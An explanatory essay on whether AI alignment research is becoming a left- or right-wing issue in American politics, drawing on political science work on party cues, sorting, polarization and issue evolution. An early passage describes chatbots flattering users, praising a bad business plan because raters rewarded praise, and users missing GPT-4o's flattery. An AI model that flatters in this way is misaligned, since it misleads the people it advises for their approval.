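# Has AI alignment research become a left-wing or right-wing issue?

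## What would make alignment research left or right?

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern field back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Governments now pay for alignment research, the companies that build AI employ people to do it, and politicians argue over laws that some of its supporters have proposed. Whether this has made the work a left-wing or right-wing cause is mostly a question about the United States, where "left" and "right" usually stand for Democrats and Republicans. The answer depends on which activity the question concerns and what it means for an issue to be left-wing or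 right-wing.

### Alignment, safety and ethics

Researchers define alignment in several ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition covers an AI system's goals, values and behavior. But scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice current research deals only with behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to align, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats this disagreement as deeper than the familiar one about which properties a good system should have.

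Flattery is one example of an alignment problem. Suppose a chatbot praises a bad business plan because people rated praise more highly during its training. Its developers wanted honest advice, so they must find out why training produced flattery, change the training, and check that the change worked. The fix can cost them money. *How political blinders hinder thought*, an online essay about philosophers' reactions to AI, reports that many users wanted OpenAI's GPT-4o model back after its successor flattered them less.

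AI safety is the wider field and movement concerned with severe harm from AI, and it includes testing and policy as well as alignment research. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and broader harms to society from widespread deployment. Malicious use shows why safety is wider than alignment, because a model that helps a user plan an attack is doing what that user intends. A safety researcher might test whether the model would give such help before it is released.

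AI ethics deals with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labor abuse. A typical project would audit hiring software to see whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions that carry existing inequities into new software. Both camps use the word "alignment", but safety researchers use it for a problem of control and ethics researchers for a problem of justice.

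They also work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted authors by the vocabulary of their papers, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, so the separation is less complete than that figure suggests. Some ethics researchers object that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. Hostility to AI safety can therefore come from people who want AI companies regulated more strictly, which a simple left-right reading would miss.

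### Political valence, valence issues, polarization and sorting

An issue, label or group has a political valence when people associate it with the left or the right. In the United States, for example, gun ownership has a much stronger political valence than bridge maintenance, which has very little.

Political scientists use a similar term for almost the opposite. Donald Stokes, in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), distinguished position-issues, on which parties and voters want different things, from valence-issues, which link a party to some condition that nearly everyone likes or dislikes. Corruption is the standard example. *Style Issues and Vote Choice*, an analysis of the contest between George McGovern and Richard Nixon, covered eleven issues. On five of them, including corruption, only one position was reasonable to present to the public, and both candidates took it. On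 such issues, parties compete over who would do the job better.

The aim of alignment research looks like what Stokes called a valence issue, one on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome, since no candidate is likely to campaign for AI that ignores its instructions. The research could still become associated with the left or the right, because people who all want AI to behave as intended may disagree about whose intentions should count, who should pay, and whether the law should require anything.

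A divide can grow through sorting or polarization, which are easy to confuse in a poll. Sorting means that party and opinion come to match more closely. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans favor public money for alignment research, and ten years later 80 of the Democrats and 20 of the Republicans do. The total in favor is still 100 and nobody's opinion has become more extreme, but the gap between the parties has grown from 0 to 60 percentage points. Polarization is movement toward opposed positions. It would occur if supporters went from wanting modest grants to wanting a vast state program while opponents went from doubting the cost to demanding a ban, even if each camp still contained as many Democrats as Republicans.

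### Two views of left and right

On one view, left and right disagree about a principle, and one can place any issue by applying it. The economist Anthony Downs, whose model Stokes criticized, placed voters and parties on a scale by how much government intervention they preferred. ICPP's *Issue Orientation and its indicator variables*, a guide to data on political parties, similarly scored support for more government activity as left, up to +5, and opposition as right, down to −5. It called the assignment arbitrary and left open whether the data would support it.

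Under this rule, a law that requires tests before a company releases a model is left-wing because it expands the role of government. A technique for reducing flattery in chatbots is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

The rival view is that left and right are bundles of opinions that coalitions put together and people then learn as if they were wholes. Its classic source is *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. Converse thought that logic explained little of this constraint, psychology more, and social life most. In his account, a tiny number of people combine ideas into a system, and everyone else learns "what goes with what,"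 often without learning why.

His examples are hard to explain by a single principle. The Shakers, a celibate religious sect that withdrew from the world, prized labor-saving machinery and built a prototype washing machine, which surprised visitors who expected them to resemble the Amish. In 1964 the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but about eighty years earlier it had formed important alliances with the urban left, which temperance doctrine justified equally well.

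Noel (2014), in *Political Ideologies and Political Parties in America*, traced the history behind this account by comparing the coalitions that pundits described in print with those the parties actually contained. He found that the liberal and conservative camps that emerged among pundits in the 1950s cut across the parties of the day, and that the parties later rearranged themselves to match. Lewis and Lewis (2022), in *The Myth of Left and Right*, go further and deny that the left-right spectrum reflects any underlying essence. They argue that people join a side, adopt its positions, and afterwards work out a story that connects those positions. In an interview for the Jack Miller Center's *Continuing the Project of Creating “a more perfect Union”*, they point out that someone who wants less violence could consistently want more control of both guns and drugs.

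Critics have found gaps in the argument. The reviewer in the Washington Examiner's *Busting the myth of Left and Right* notes that opinions would cluster by party even if the distinction were real, because left-wingers would join one party and right-wingers the other, so clustering alone cannot show which theory is right. An essayist for Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, asks what, if anything, unites the movements that people have called left-wing in different centuries and countries. An account of how today's Americans pick up their beliefs does not answer that question.

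The bundle view seems to fit a new and technical subject better, though. The mathematics of alignment is not inherently left-wing or right-wing, so the field's political side would depend on who takes it up and could change, as it did with temperance. The principle view still applies to some extent to laws, since people who already favor regulation are more likely to support a proposal to regulate companies.

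### What can carry a valence

"Alignment research" in political argument can mean at least five things, and any of them could acquire a side without the others.

Research methods are the least likely thing to make alignment research left or right, but they could. For example, a government could suppress criticism by training a model to refuse certain requests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Ball and Hackemann on this danger of censorship and manipulation. People who fear that use may come to distrust the method.

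Alignment research can take on a political association from the people who do it, whatever they study. *How political blinders hinder thought* reports that when a philosophy blog discussed how the AI company Anthropic shapes its model's character, the most popular comment dismissed the subject as pointless "tech bro talking points". The commenter also argued that AI systems are not agents. The essay replies that harmful outputs are worth preventing whether or not the system producing them is an agent. One comment thread doesn't show how common this reaction is, but it does show contempt for a group of people extending to the questions they ask.

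A government can drop the label "AI safety" and still want to spend more on alignment research. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That July the institute launched a fund of over £15 million for alignment research, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

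Proposed AI safety policies raise questions about government and corporate power that alignment research does not. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) identifies two unlikely allies on these questions: Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm of the libertarian Marc Andreessen, and the Open Markets Institute, a leading advocate of stricter antitrust law. Both had warned that large AI companies might turn regulation to their own advantage. Someone could share that fear and still support much more funding for alignment research.

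The last issues are those adjacent to alignment research, above all data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports research into interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also eases environmental permitting for data centers, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). A voter who dislikes the plan because a data center is being built nearby has expressed no opinion about interpretability.

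### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence can show whether alignment research leans left or right. None is enough on its own, and two results support each other only if they concern the same thing. For example, a party-line vote on AI regulation does not confirm a partisan gap in opinion about alignment research.

A partisan gap in opinion is the most direct measure of whether ordinary voters divide. A small gap may only be sampling error. With random samples of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and opinion near an even split, the margin of error on the difference is about six points (1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062). Even a large gap doesn't necessarily put the parties on opposite sides. If 80% of one party and 65% of the other support a measure, the gap is 15 points, but majorities of both are in favor. The gap alone also doesn't show why the parties differ. It may reflect differences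 in age, sex or religion between them, or trust in whoever is president.

Party-line behavior by lawmakers means votes or bill sponsorship that divide most Democrats from most Republicans. It shows how the parties have taken up an issue, sometimes before the public has noticed, but it is poor evidence of what voters think. Converse warned that a legislator's opinions are far more closely connected to one another than those of the people who vote for that legislator. Bills also combine measures, so a lawmaker who likes a bill's research funding may still vote against it because it includes preemption, the use of federal law to block state laws. Leaders choose which bills reach a vote, so a short voting record may be unrepresentative.

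An experiment can measure how much support for a research program changes when a label or party is attached to it. Researchers describe the same program to randomly chosen groups, add the words "AI safety" or a party's endorsement for some of them, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, any difference beyond sampling error must come from the added words. The label has a political valence if it raises support in one party and lowers it in the other. If support falls by ten points among Democrats and Republicans alike, the label is simply unpopular. A party's endorsement is an elite cue, which signals to people which position belongs to their side. A strong response to it shows only that the issue could become partisan, and may mean that respondents had no settled view beforehand.

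Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles a problem better. Testing for it can detect a political advantage where everyone wants the same outcome, which a question about goals would miss, but it cannot show that the parties disagree about what to do. In a comparative study of parties' reputations for competence, Green and Jennings found that parties regularly gain and lose ownership of issues, and that partisanship strongly affects how people judge performance. Because partisans tend to credit their own side, the answers of independents and the number of people who name neither party are more informative than the total.

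Finally, alignment research could have a lopsided membership, meaning that markedly more of the people who do the work are on one political side. Surveys, party registration or donations could show this. The right comparison is with similar professions, since a leftward tilt among alignment researchers would mean little if other computer scientists leaned equally far. Even a real surplus doesn't show whether the methods favor a side, or whether the public knows or cares who uses them, though opponents can cite it.

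## How do voters learn which side of a new issue is theirs?

Few people have a settled opinion on whether governments should fund alignment research. If the parties divided over it, most voters would have to learn from others which position was their side's. Converse argued that people learn "what goes with what" this way. The political scientist John Zaller described the process step by step in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), and his model is still a common starting point.

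### Receive, accept, sample

In Zaller's model, a person first receives a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics receive more messages. The person then accepts or rejects it. Zaller assumed that people reject messages that clash with their general outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, and a party label makes it easy to notice. The messages they accept stay in memory as reasons for or against something. When a pollster asks a question, people answer using whichever reasons come to mind first. On an unfamiliar subject, they may have had no opinion until someone asked.

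A president's endorsement can split the parties on a new issue. In a made-up example, 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a rule that requires companies to test new AI models. A Democratic president endorses the rule, and half of all voters hear about it. Democrats take the endorsement as a cue to support the rule, and Republicans take it as a cue to oppose it. Of the people who hear about the endorsement and disagree with their own side, 30% switch to their side's position.

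Among 100 Democrats, 40 opposed the rule. Of those, 20 hear the cue and 6 switch, so support rises from 60% to 66%. Among 100 Republicans, 60 supported the rule. Of those, 30 hear the cue and 9 switch, so support falls from 60% to 51%. The parties now differ by 15 points, although nobody has learned anything new about the rule. Majorities of both still favor it. If a second endorsement works the same way, support moves to about 71% among Democrats and 43% among Republicans, which puts the majorities of the two parties on opposite sides.

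With parties of equal size, the endorsement also lowers total support for the rule from 60% to 58.5%, because there were more Republican supporters to lose than Democratic opponents to win over. Under these assumptions, a president's endorsement lowers support for any proposal that most people already like. The result depends on Republicans reacting against the president as strongly as Democrats follow him. If Republicans ignored him, the gap between the parties would be only 6 points and total support would rise.

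Voters also differ in how much attention they pay to politics. A message changes someone's mind only if the person both receives it and accepts it, so the chance of change is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of then accepting it. Of the messages that conflict with their outlook, people who ignore the news might receive 10% and accept 80% of those, which gives an 8% chance of change. Moderately attentive people might receive half and accept half of those, for a 25% chance, while very attentive people might receive 90% but accept only 10% of those, for a 9% chance. Zaller therefore expected moderately attentive people to be the most likely to change their minds in many cases. He also expected that when party leaders disagree, the most attentive voters divide furthest, because they are the ones who know what their side thinks.

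*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) describes one of Zaller's examples. In 1971 President Nixon, a Republican, imposed wage and price controls, an unusual step for his party. Many ordinary Republicans then changed their minds about such controls.

### Endorsements against content

*Party Over Policy* (2003) reports experiments by Geoffrey Cohen that could show what people would have thought without the cue, which a historical case cannot do. He recruited 79 students, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, all with strong feelings about welfare, and gave each an invented newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, job training and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. No real program at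 the time was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second.

Some students also read in the report that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, while others read the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Plan and endorsement | Liberals' average rating | Conservatives' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
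| Harsh, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberal students liked a harsh plan backed by Democrats far better than a generous plan backed by Republicans, while conservative students preferred the generous plan. Yet on a 7-point scale, the students rated the details of the plan (5.71) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) as much stronger influences on their views than the beliefs of a typical Democrat or Republican (3.25).

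A second study, of 54 liberals, didn't tell some of them which plan their party backed. Judging by content alone, those students preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31. Students who were told that their party backed the other plan preferred that one instead, and those who said they knew a lot about welfare were no less affected by the endorsement.

In a third study, conservatives who saw a party cue remembered as many details as those who didn't, so they had not simply stopped reading. The last study suggests that the cue instead changed how people pictured the policy. Cohen described a job-training program to 49 liberal students and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. Those students were more likely to picture menial work, while the others were more likely to picture good jobs. The cue also changed the editorials they wrote, from 76% in favor of the program without it to 71%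 against with it.

The samples were small and Cohen chose students with firm partisan views, so we can infer little about the average voter from the size of these effects. He also expected cues to work only when the subject is ambiguous enough for people to reinterpret it and the group seems relevant to it. Alignment research is certainly ambiguous to most people, but they may not yet see why a party's opinion of it should matter.

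### Trump as an experiment

Donald Trump's record let researchers repeat the test without inventing anything. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at various times, so a survey could truthfully attribute either to him. In *Does Party Trump Ideology* (2019), Barber and Pope used his actual statements and found that many people adopted whichever position was attributed to him. This was most common among people with little political knowledge, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who called themselves conservative. The last group is surprising because people who are conservative by conviction should have resisted a liberal cue.

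The same researchers then tested whether people follow partisan cues less readily on issues they care about. For *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* (2023), they asked 978 people before the 2018 midterm elections how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Afterward, they asked the same people for their positions on those issues. To each question they randomly attached a cue that Trump took the liberal side, a cue that he took the conservative side, or no cue.

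The earlier result held up. Among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, a liberal cue moved answers by 0.22 on a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), equivalent to 11 in every 100 switching from opposition to support. Among Republicans who did not care at all, the shift was 0.32, or 16 in every 100. By contrast, conservative cues moved Republicans who cared very much by 0.18 and had no clear effect on those who did not care.

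The estimates for people who cared least are imprecise, partly because few people say they don't care about an issue. But the pattern makes sense, because a leader can more easily move committed supporters further in the direction they already lean than away from it. Barber and Pope also concede that they cannot tell loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the Republican Party, which matters for predicting what happens when another politician takes up an issue.

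An ordinary party member seems to influence voters less than a leader does. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults talk to a chatbot about a political issue of their choice. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed with the participant. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party made people feel less close to that party but did not change their position on the issue. This is consistent with what Barber and Pope found, since participants had picked an issue that mattered to them, but a few minutes with a chatbot is also a much weaker cue than a president's endorsement.

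Information can weaken cues too. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes experiments by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people who received clear information about a policy relied less on their party. Encouraging people to think harder without giving them that information made no measurable difference. But information does not reliably weaken cues, since participants in Cohen's experiments all had the details of the plan and still followed the party cue.

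### Following leaders outside the laboratory

In a real campaign, it is much harder to tell whether voters chose a candidate because of the candidate's views or took their views from the candidate. If a poll finds that people who plan to vote for a candidate share the candidate's views on pensions, either explanation would fit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare on the political scientist Gabriel Lenz call this problem "observational equivalence."

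In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz addressed this problem with panel studies, which interview the same people several times. He took people's opinions from before an issue became prominent in a campaign and looked at what changed afterwards. In the American presidential election of 2000, for instance, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. A supporter of his opponent, Al Gore, who liked the idea in the summer might move toward Bush or turn against the plan after learning where the candidates stood. Moving toward Bush would suggest that voters choose candidates based on policy, while turning against the plan would suggest that they adopt their candidate's positions.

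In YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012), Lenz reported that, across the campaigns he studied, people's earlier policy views rarely led them to change their vote or even their approval of a candidate. They usually picked a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopted the candidate's positions. But Barber and Pope cite work by Mummolo and colleagues in which issues that voters considered important could lead them away from their usual party.

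Field experiments support Lenz's account of the direction of influence. In a summary for the research network EGAP, Kuipers describes a project that tested whether politicians change minds by giving good reasons or simply by taking a position. Researchers worked with American state legislators, who wrote letters to their constituents. Voters often adopted the legislator's position even when the letter offered little justification, and they did not think worse of legislators who took positions the voters had opposed.

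Two European studies covered policies with real consequences for the people surveyed. PoliSciData's *Danish Voters Flip Policy Views Instantly as Party Stances Change* summarizes a panel study that was already under way when Danish parties reversed their positions on two welfare policies. Citizens' opinions changed immediately and substantially, sometimes against their earlier views. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found that Finnish voters also moved toward welfare reforms that their preferred parties introduced. Researchers did not control these events, so something besides the parties' decisions may have contributed. Still, people may have depended on the benefits involved, so it is less likely that party cues work only on trivial or imaginary policies.

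### How much is chance?

If people take their position from their side, the side's position could be an accident. To test this, Macy and colleagues recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans online for two experiments. In each, they randomly assigned participants to ten separate groups, which they called worlds, so that the same issues could become political independently in different groups. Participants judged up to twenty statements on subjects that might one day become controversial, such as robot lawyers and banning cryptocurrencies. The researchers had chosen statements with as little existing party lean as they could find.

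None of the participants knew that there were other worlds. In two of the ten, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far in their own world. The statement appeared in blue if it was the Democrats, red if it was the Republicans, and purple if the parties were level. Each answer updated the display for the next person.

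A few early answers could tip a statement toward one party. Suppose that, by luck, four of the first five Democrats to see the statement on robot lawyers agree with it, and only two of the first five Republicans do. The next participants see it in blue. Some Democrats who would have disagreed now agree, some Republicans who would have agreed now disagree, and the statement stays blue. It would turn red only if a run of later participants broke with their own party.

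The first experiment had 2,271 participants. In the worlds without information, no statement divided the parties by more than chance would explain. Where people could see the colors, the average gap between the parties rose from 10 to 29 points among those with a strong party identity, and from 8 to 21 among everyone else. The direction of these gaps varied from world to world. In one, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the positions were reversed. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favorable in some worlds and Republicans in others. When the researchers compared pairs of these worlds, the party in favor differed 49% of the time, about what would be expected by chance.

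Combinations of opinions formed in the same way. How two opinions went together in one world explained, on average, only 3% of the variation in how they went together in another. In one world, Republicans supported the statements on great books, obedience and gasoline engines, while Democrats supported those on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and loyalty to one's group. It would not be hard to invent a philosophy that explained why these opinions belonged together.

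The first ten people to answer strongly influenced everyone who came later. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among the rest, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The gap in the worlds without information, the best measure of a statement's natural appeal to each party, correlated with the gap among the rest at only 0.18. The article later gives this figure as 0.43, but the first ten answers are the better predictor either way.

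In the second experiment, 2,310 participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement, and they first had to choose an explanation for their party's position. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but it had the opposite effect, apparently because people started thinking about which party a statement would suit. A statement's natural appeal now correlated with the outcome at 0.69, and the first ten answers at only 0.42. Chance seems to matter most when people have no strong reason to connect a subject with either party.

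An online experiment like this differs from politics in ways that could make cascades stronger or weaker. The colored text and the phrase "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" in each question encouraged people to answer as partisans. Participants also saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny early lead looked the same as a large one. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic, because people usually know which party supports something without knowing the percentages. Arguments between participants, campaigns and news coverage would probably make a cascade stronger, but the experiment included none of these.

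The largest difference between the experiment and politics is who takes a position first. In the experiment it was whoever happened to log on first, while in politics it is usually presidents, legislators, commentators and organized groups. They have allies to please and elections to win, so their choices are less random than the first ten answers to an online survey. The experiment is good evidence that voters would accept quite different assignments of new issues to parties, but it does not show that politicians make those assignments at random. Macy and colleagues do not dispute that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on subjects such as abortion.

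### Explanations that rest on content

Two psychological theories give an issue's content a larger role in determining which side people take. According to the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people tend to hold beliefs about danger that fit their values and keep them in good standing with others who share those values. The theory focuses on how people feel about social hierarchy and about the balance between the individual and the community. Someone who values private enterprise, for example, has a reason to doubt a risk if acknowledging it would justify restrictions on business. On this theory, the first people to take a position on an issue cannot assign it to just any side, because some positions fit a group's values much better than others.

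The study closest to the case of AI is *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), which also looked at an unfamiliar technology. Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and dangers and gave others no information. Among those given no information, people with different values judged the technology in much the same way. Among those who read the account, more individualist and hierarchical people saw more benefit and more egalitarian and communitarian people saw more risk, even though neither party had endorsed a position. If that result carries over to AI, teaching people about AI could divide them even if politicians stayed silent.

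Cultural cognition has some weaknesses. The questions used to measure people's values cover things like government interference and equality, so they overlap with ordinary political ideology. There is also evidence against a well-known extension of the theory, which claims that skill makes bias worse. Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers were more likely to misread gun control data in their own side's favor. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Their finding does not undermine the theory's broader claim about values.

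Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed a more specific mechanism in *Solution Aversion* (2014), in which people deny a problem because they dislike its usual remedy. In one of their experiments, Republicans read a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a proposed policy. When the policy was government regulation, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% when it was a free-market approach such as green technology. The remedy made little difference to Democrats. But liberals who favored gun control showed a similar tendency, playing down the danger of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

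Each of these experiments had fewer than 200 participants, so the 33-point difference could easily be an overestimate. The experiments also measured only what people said immediately after reading. If the theory is right, people who dislike regulation should be more willing to accept that AI is dangerous when the proposed response is research funding than when it is a licensing law. The laws that advocates propose could then affect whether people believe in the problem that alignment research tries to solve.

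### Party cues and AI policy

None of these experiments attached a party's endorsement to a proposal on AI safety. The closest is the robot-lawyer statement in Macy and colleagues' experiment. Democrats supported it and Republicans opposed it in one world, but the results give no reason to expect the same division elsewhere. The statement was also about who should do legal work, which is a different question from whether AI systems behave as their developers intend.

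*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares public opinion in Germany and the United States, hypothesizes that support for restricting what chatbots say depends partly on the restriction's stated purpose. It predicts that Republicans will oppose moderation of AI output meant to reduce bias or to portray society as it ought to be, but will more readily accept moderation meant for safety, which fits conservative ideas of security and protection. In Germany, it predicts that Green Party supporters will favor moderation for any of these reasons, with no consistent differences among the other parties. These predictions are about how voters react to a restriction's purpose, and a politician's endorsement might override that reaction.

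An experiment could separate the influence of party endorsements from that of the policy itself by varying both. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read about either a plan to fund alignment research or a law requiring licenses for powerful models, endorsed by either Democratic or Republican leaders. If voters behaved like Cohen's students, Republicans would support even the licensing law when their own leaders backed it. If Campbell and Kay are right, Republicans who read about the licensing law would also be more likely to doubt that AI is dangerous than those who read about the funding plan, whichever party's leaders had endorsed the policy.

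## Do issues become partisan because they offer a route to power?

Politicians choose sides more carefully than the first participants in Macy and colleagues' experiment did. One simple explanation for their choices is that they take up an issue when it can help them gain power. If so, AI safety could become partisan as soon as some politician can gain enough from it, whatever its researchers do.

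As it stands, the explanation is too loose to test. If everything politicians do counts as seeking power, no outcome could contradict it. It also doesn't explain why, when one party takes a popular position, the other would oppose it instead of copying it. A valence issue such as corruption, for example, can help challengers win office without dividing the parties.

### Votes, offices and AI itself

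The most familiar route to power is winning votes. Patheos' *AI as Political Issue*, a blog post, quotes an account of Democratic pollsters, consultants and officials who want their party to be openly anti-AI. They see a chance to turn anxiety about jobs and energy costs into a populist movement. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026), a British commentary, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made AI a major campaign topic, while some in the Trump movement are promoting their own populist AI agenda.

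An issue can also justify new government powers. Suppose a law requires companies to get a license before they release a powerful AI model. Whoever runs the licensing office can delay a company's product or attach conditions to it. A party therefore has a reason to support the law if it expects to control the office, and to fear it if it expects to be out of government, even if no voter cares. If this drives party positions, they should change when control of the government changes.

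An issue may also become partisan because its subject is itself a source of power. If advanced AI could replace large numbers of soldiers, officials and scientists, whoever controlled it would need fewer people's cooperation to govern. *The realpolitik AI*, a blog post about political alliances, comes closest to making this version of the claim: "Political language follows the seat of power," and AI will become "the ultimate throne." It predicts that politicians will at first describe AI in terms of their old disputes, and later describe those disputes in terms of AI.

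Alignment research matters more if people are competing to control AI itself, because techniques that make a system follow instructions also help determine whose instructions it follows. But that struggle could set companies against governments, a president against Congress, or one country against another, rather than left against right. When Congress debated atomic energy in 1946, for example, a central dispute was whether civilians or the armed forces should control it.

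### Why losers raise new issues

Political scientists have mostly studied the competition for votes and office. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight with a crowd watching. The crowd far outnumbers the two fighters, so the result depends on who joins in. The winning fighter wants the crowd to stay out, while the loser has good reason to draw it in.

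Suppose an AI company privately persuades a government agency to drop a testing rule. The researchers who wanted the rule have lost, so they go to journalists and legislators. Each new participant brings allies and opponents, and the dispute begins to resemble their existing party conflict. Schattschneider also thought that a new conflict threatens old alliances, because people who agree about taxes may disagree about AI. A party winning on the old issues therefore has a reason to keep new ones off the agenda.

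William Riker developed this idea in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). A party that keeps losing on the main issue of the day can look for another one that splits the majority. If 40 of 100 voters support a party because of its tax policy, it can win a majority by keeping them and attracting 11 of the other 60 with an issue they care about more than taxes. In Riker's main example, he argued that opponents of the dominant Democrats tried many issues in the decades before the Civil War, and that the extension of slavery finally divided northern Democrats from southern ones. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with less than 40% of the popular vote.

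In Riker's account, most new issues fail, and the few that succeed are easy to recognize only afterward. This limits what the theory can predict about AI. Under the theory, losing politicians have a reason to try the issue but little reason to expect it to work.

Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt applied similar reasoning to European party systems in *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020). Established parties that alternate in government have little reason to shift attention from the issues that got them elected. Challenger parties, which have not governed, look for issues that divide the established parties' voters. European integration suited challengers because the main center-left and center-right parties in many countries supported it, while many of their voters did not. New parties rarely succeed in the United States, so the equivalent there would probably be a party faction or a primary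 candidate.

AI could offer a route to power in either American party. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders argues that it divides politicians, donors and policy experts within both, with pro-AI Democrats opposing Sanders and the technology investors around Trump opposing the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Politicians who use such an issue against the other party therefore also risk harming their own.

### Race as the standard case

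*Issue Evolution* (1989), a book on race in American politics by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, is the best-known study of an issue that changed sides. Before the 1960s, the parties in Congress did not divide over civil rights as they do now. In the Senate's final vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 27 of 33 Republicans and 46 of 67 Democrats voted in favor. That year the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, opposed the act, while President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, championed it. According to Carmines and Stimson, politicians moved first, activists followed, and ordinary voters gradually learned that the parties differed and adjusted their loyalties.

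The case supports the claim that politicians can make an issue partisan, but it is weaker evidence that they do so to gain power. Goldwater won only Arizona and five southern states in 1964. His position helped Republicans win the South in later decades, but a politician who wanted to win that year would have had good reason to choose differently. Conviction, or the wishes of the activists who nominated him, may explain his choice better.

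Saunders accepts that race started the change but disputes how it spread. He and Alan Abramowitz argued in a 1998 article that once the parties had made their differences clear, voters who already had consistently liberal or conservative views moved to the party that matched them. In both accounts, politicians have to take distinct positions before voters can respond. The accounts differ over how voters respond, and Saunders thinks this difference matters for AI. If voters follow leaders, the parties could make AI either a left-wing or a right-wing issue. If voters instead choose the party that fits their existing views, what they already think about regulation, innovation and job losses would limit what leaders could do with AI.

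### When is it worth opposing something popular?

If one party adopts AI safety, the other won't necessarily oppose it, though people who discuss the issue sometimes assume it will. A hypothetical election shows why. Parties A and B have 50 voters each, and 40 of A's voters and 30 of B's favor regulating AI. Ten percent of all voters would switch parties over the issue if the other party agreed with them and their own did not.

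If A supports regulation and B opposes it, B loses 10% of its 30 voters who support regulation, which is 3 voters. A loses 10% of its 10 voters who oppose it, which is 1. A therefore leads 52 to 48. If B then supports regulation too, nobody has a reason to switch, and each party has 50 voters again. In Anthony Downs's model, two parties that want only votes move toward the same popular position for this reason.

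More generally, if *a* of A's voters and *b* of B's voters favor regulation, and a share *s* of voters would switch parties over it, A gains a net *s* × (*a* + *b* − 50) voters by being the only party to support it. In the example, that is 0.1 × (40 + 30 − 50) = 2. Whether A gains depends only on the total number of supporters, so B would lose votes by opposing regulation that most voters favor, even if most of its own voters oppose it.

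If only popularity mattered, A and B would therefore end up agreeing, so the division can last only if B has another reason not to adopt A's position. Opponents may care more about the issue than supporters do. Or donors may reward B for its opposition, for instance by paying for advertisements that win over 3 of A's voters.

| Situation | A's voters | B's voters |
|---|---|---|
| A supports regulation, B opposes it | 52 | 48 |
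| Both support regulation | 50 | 50 |
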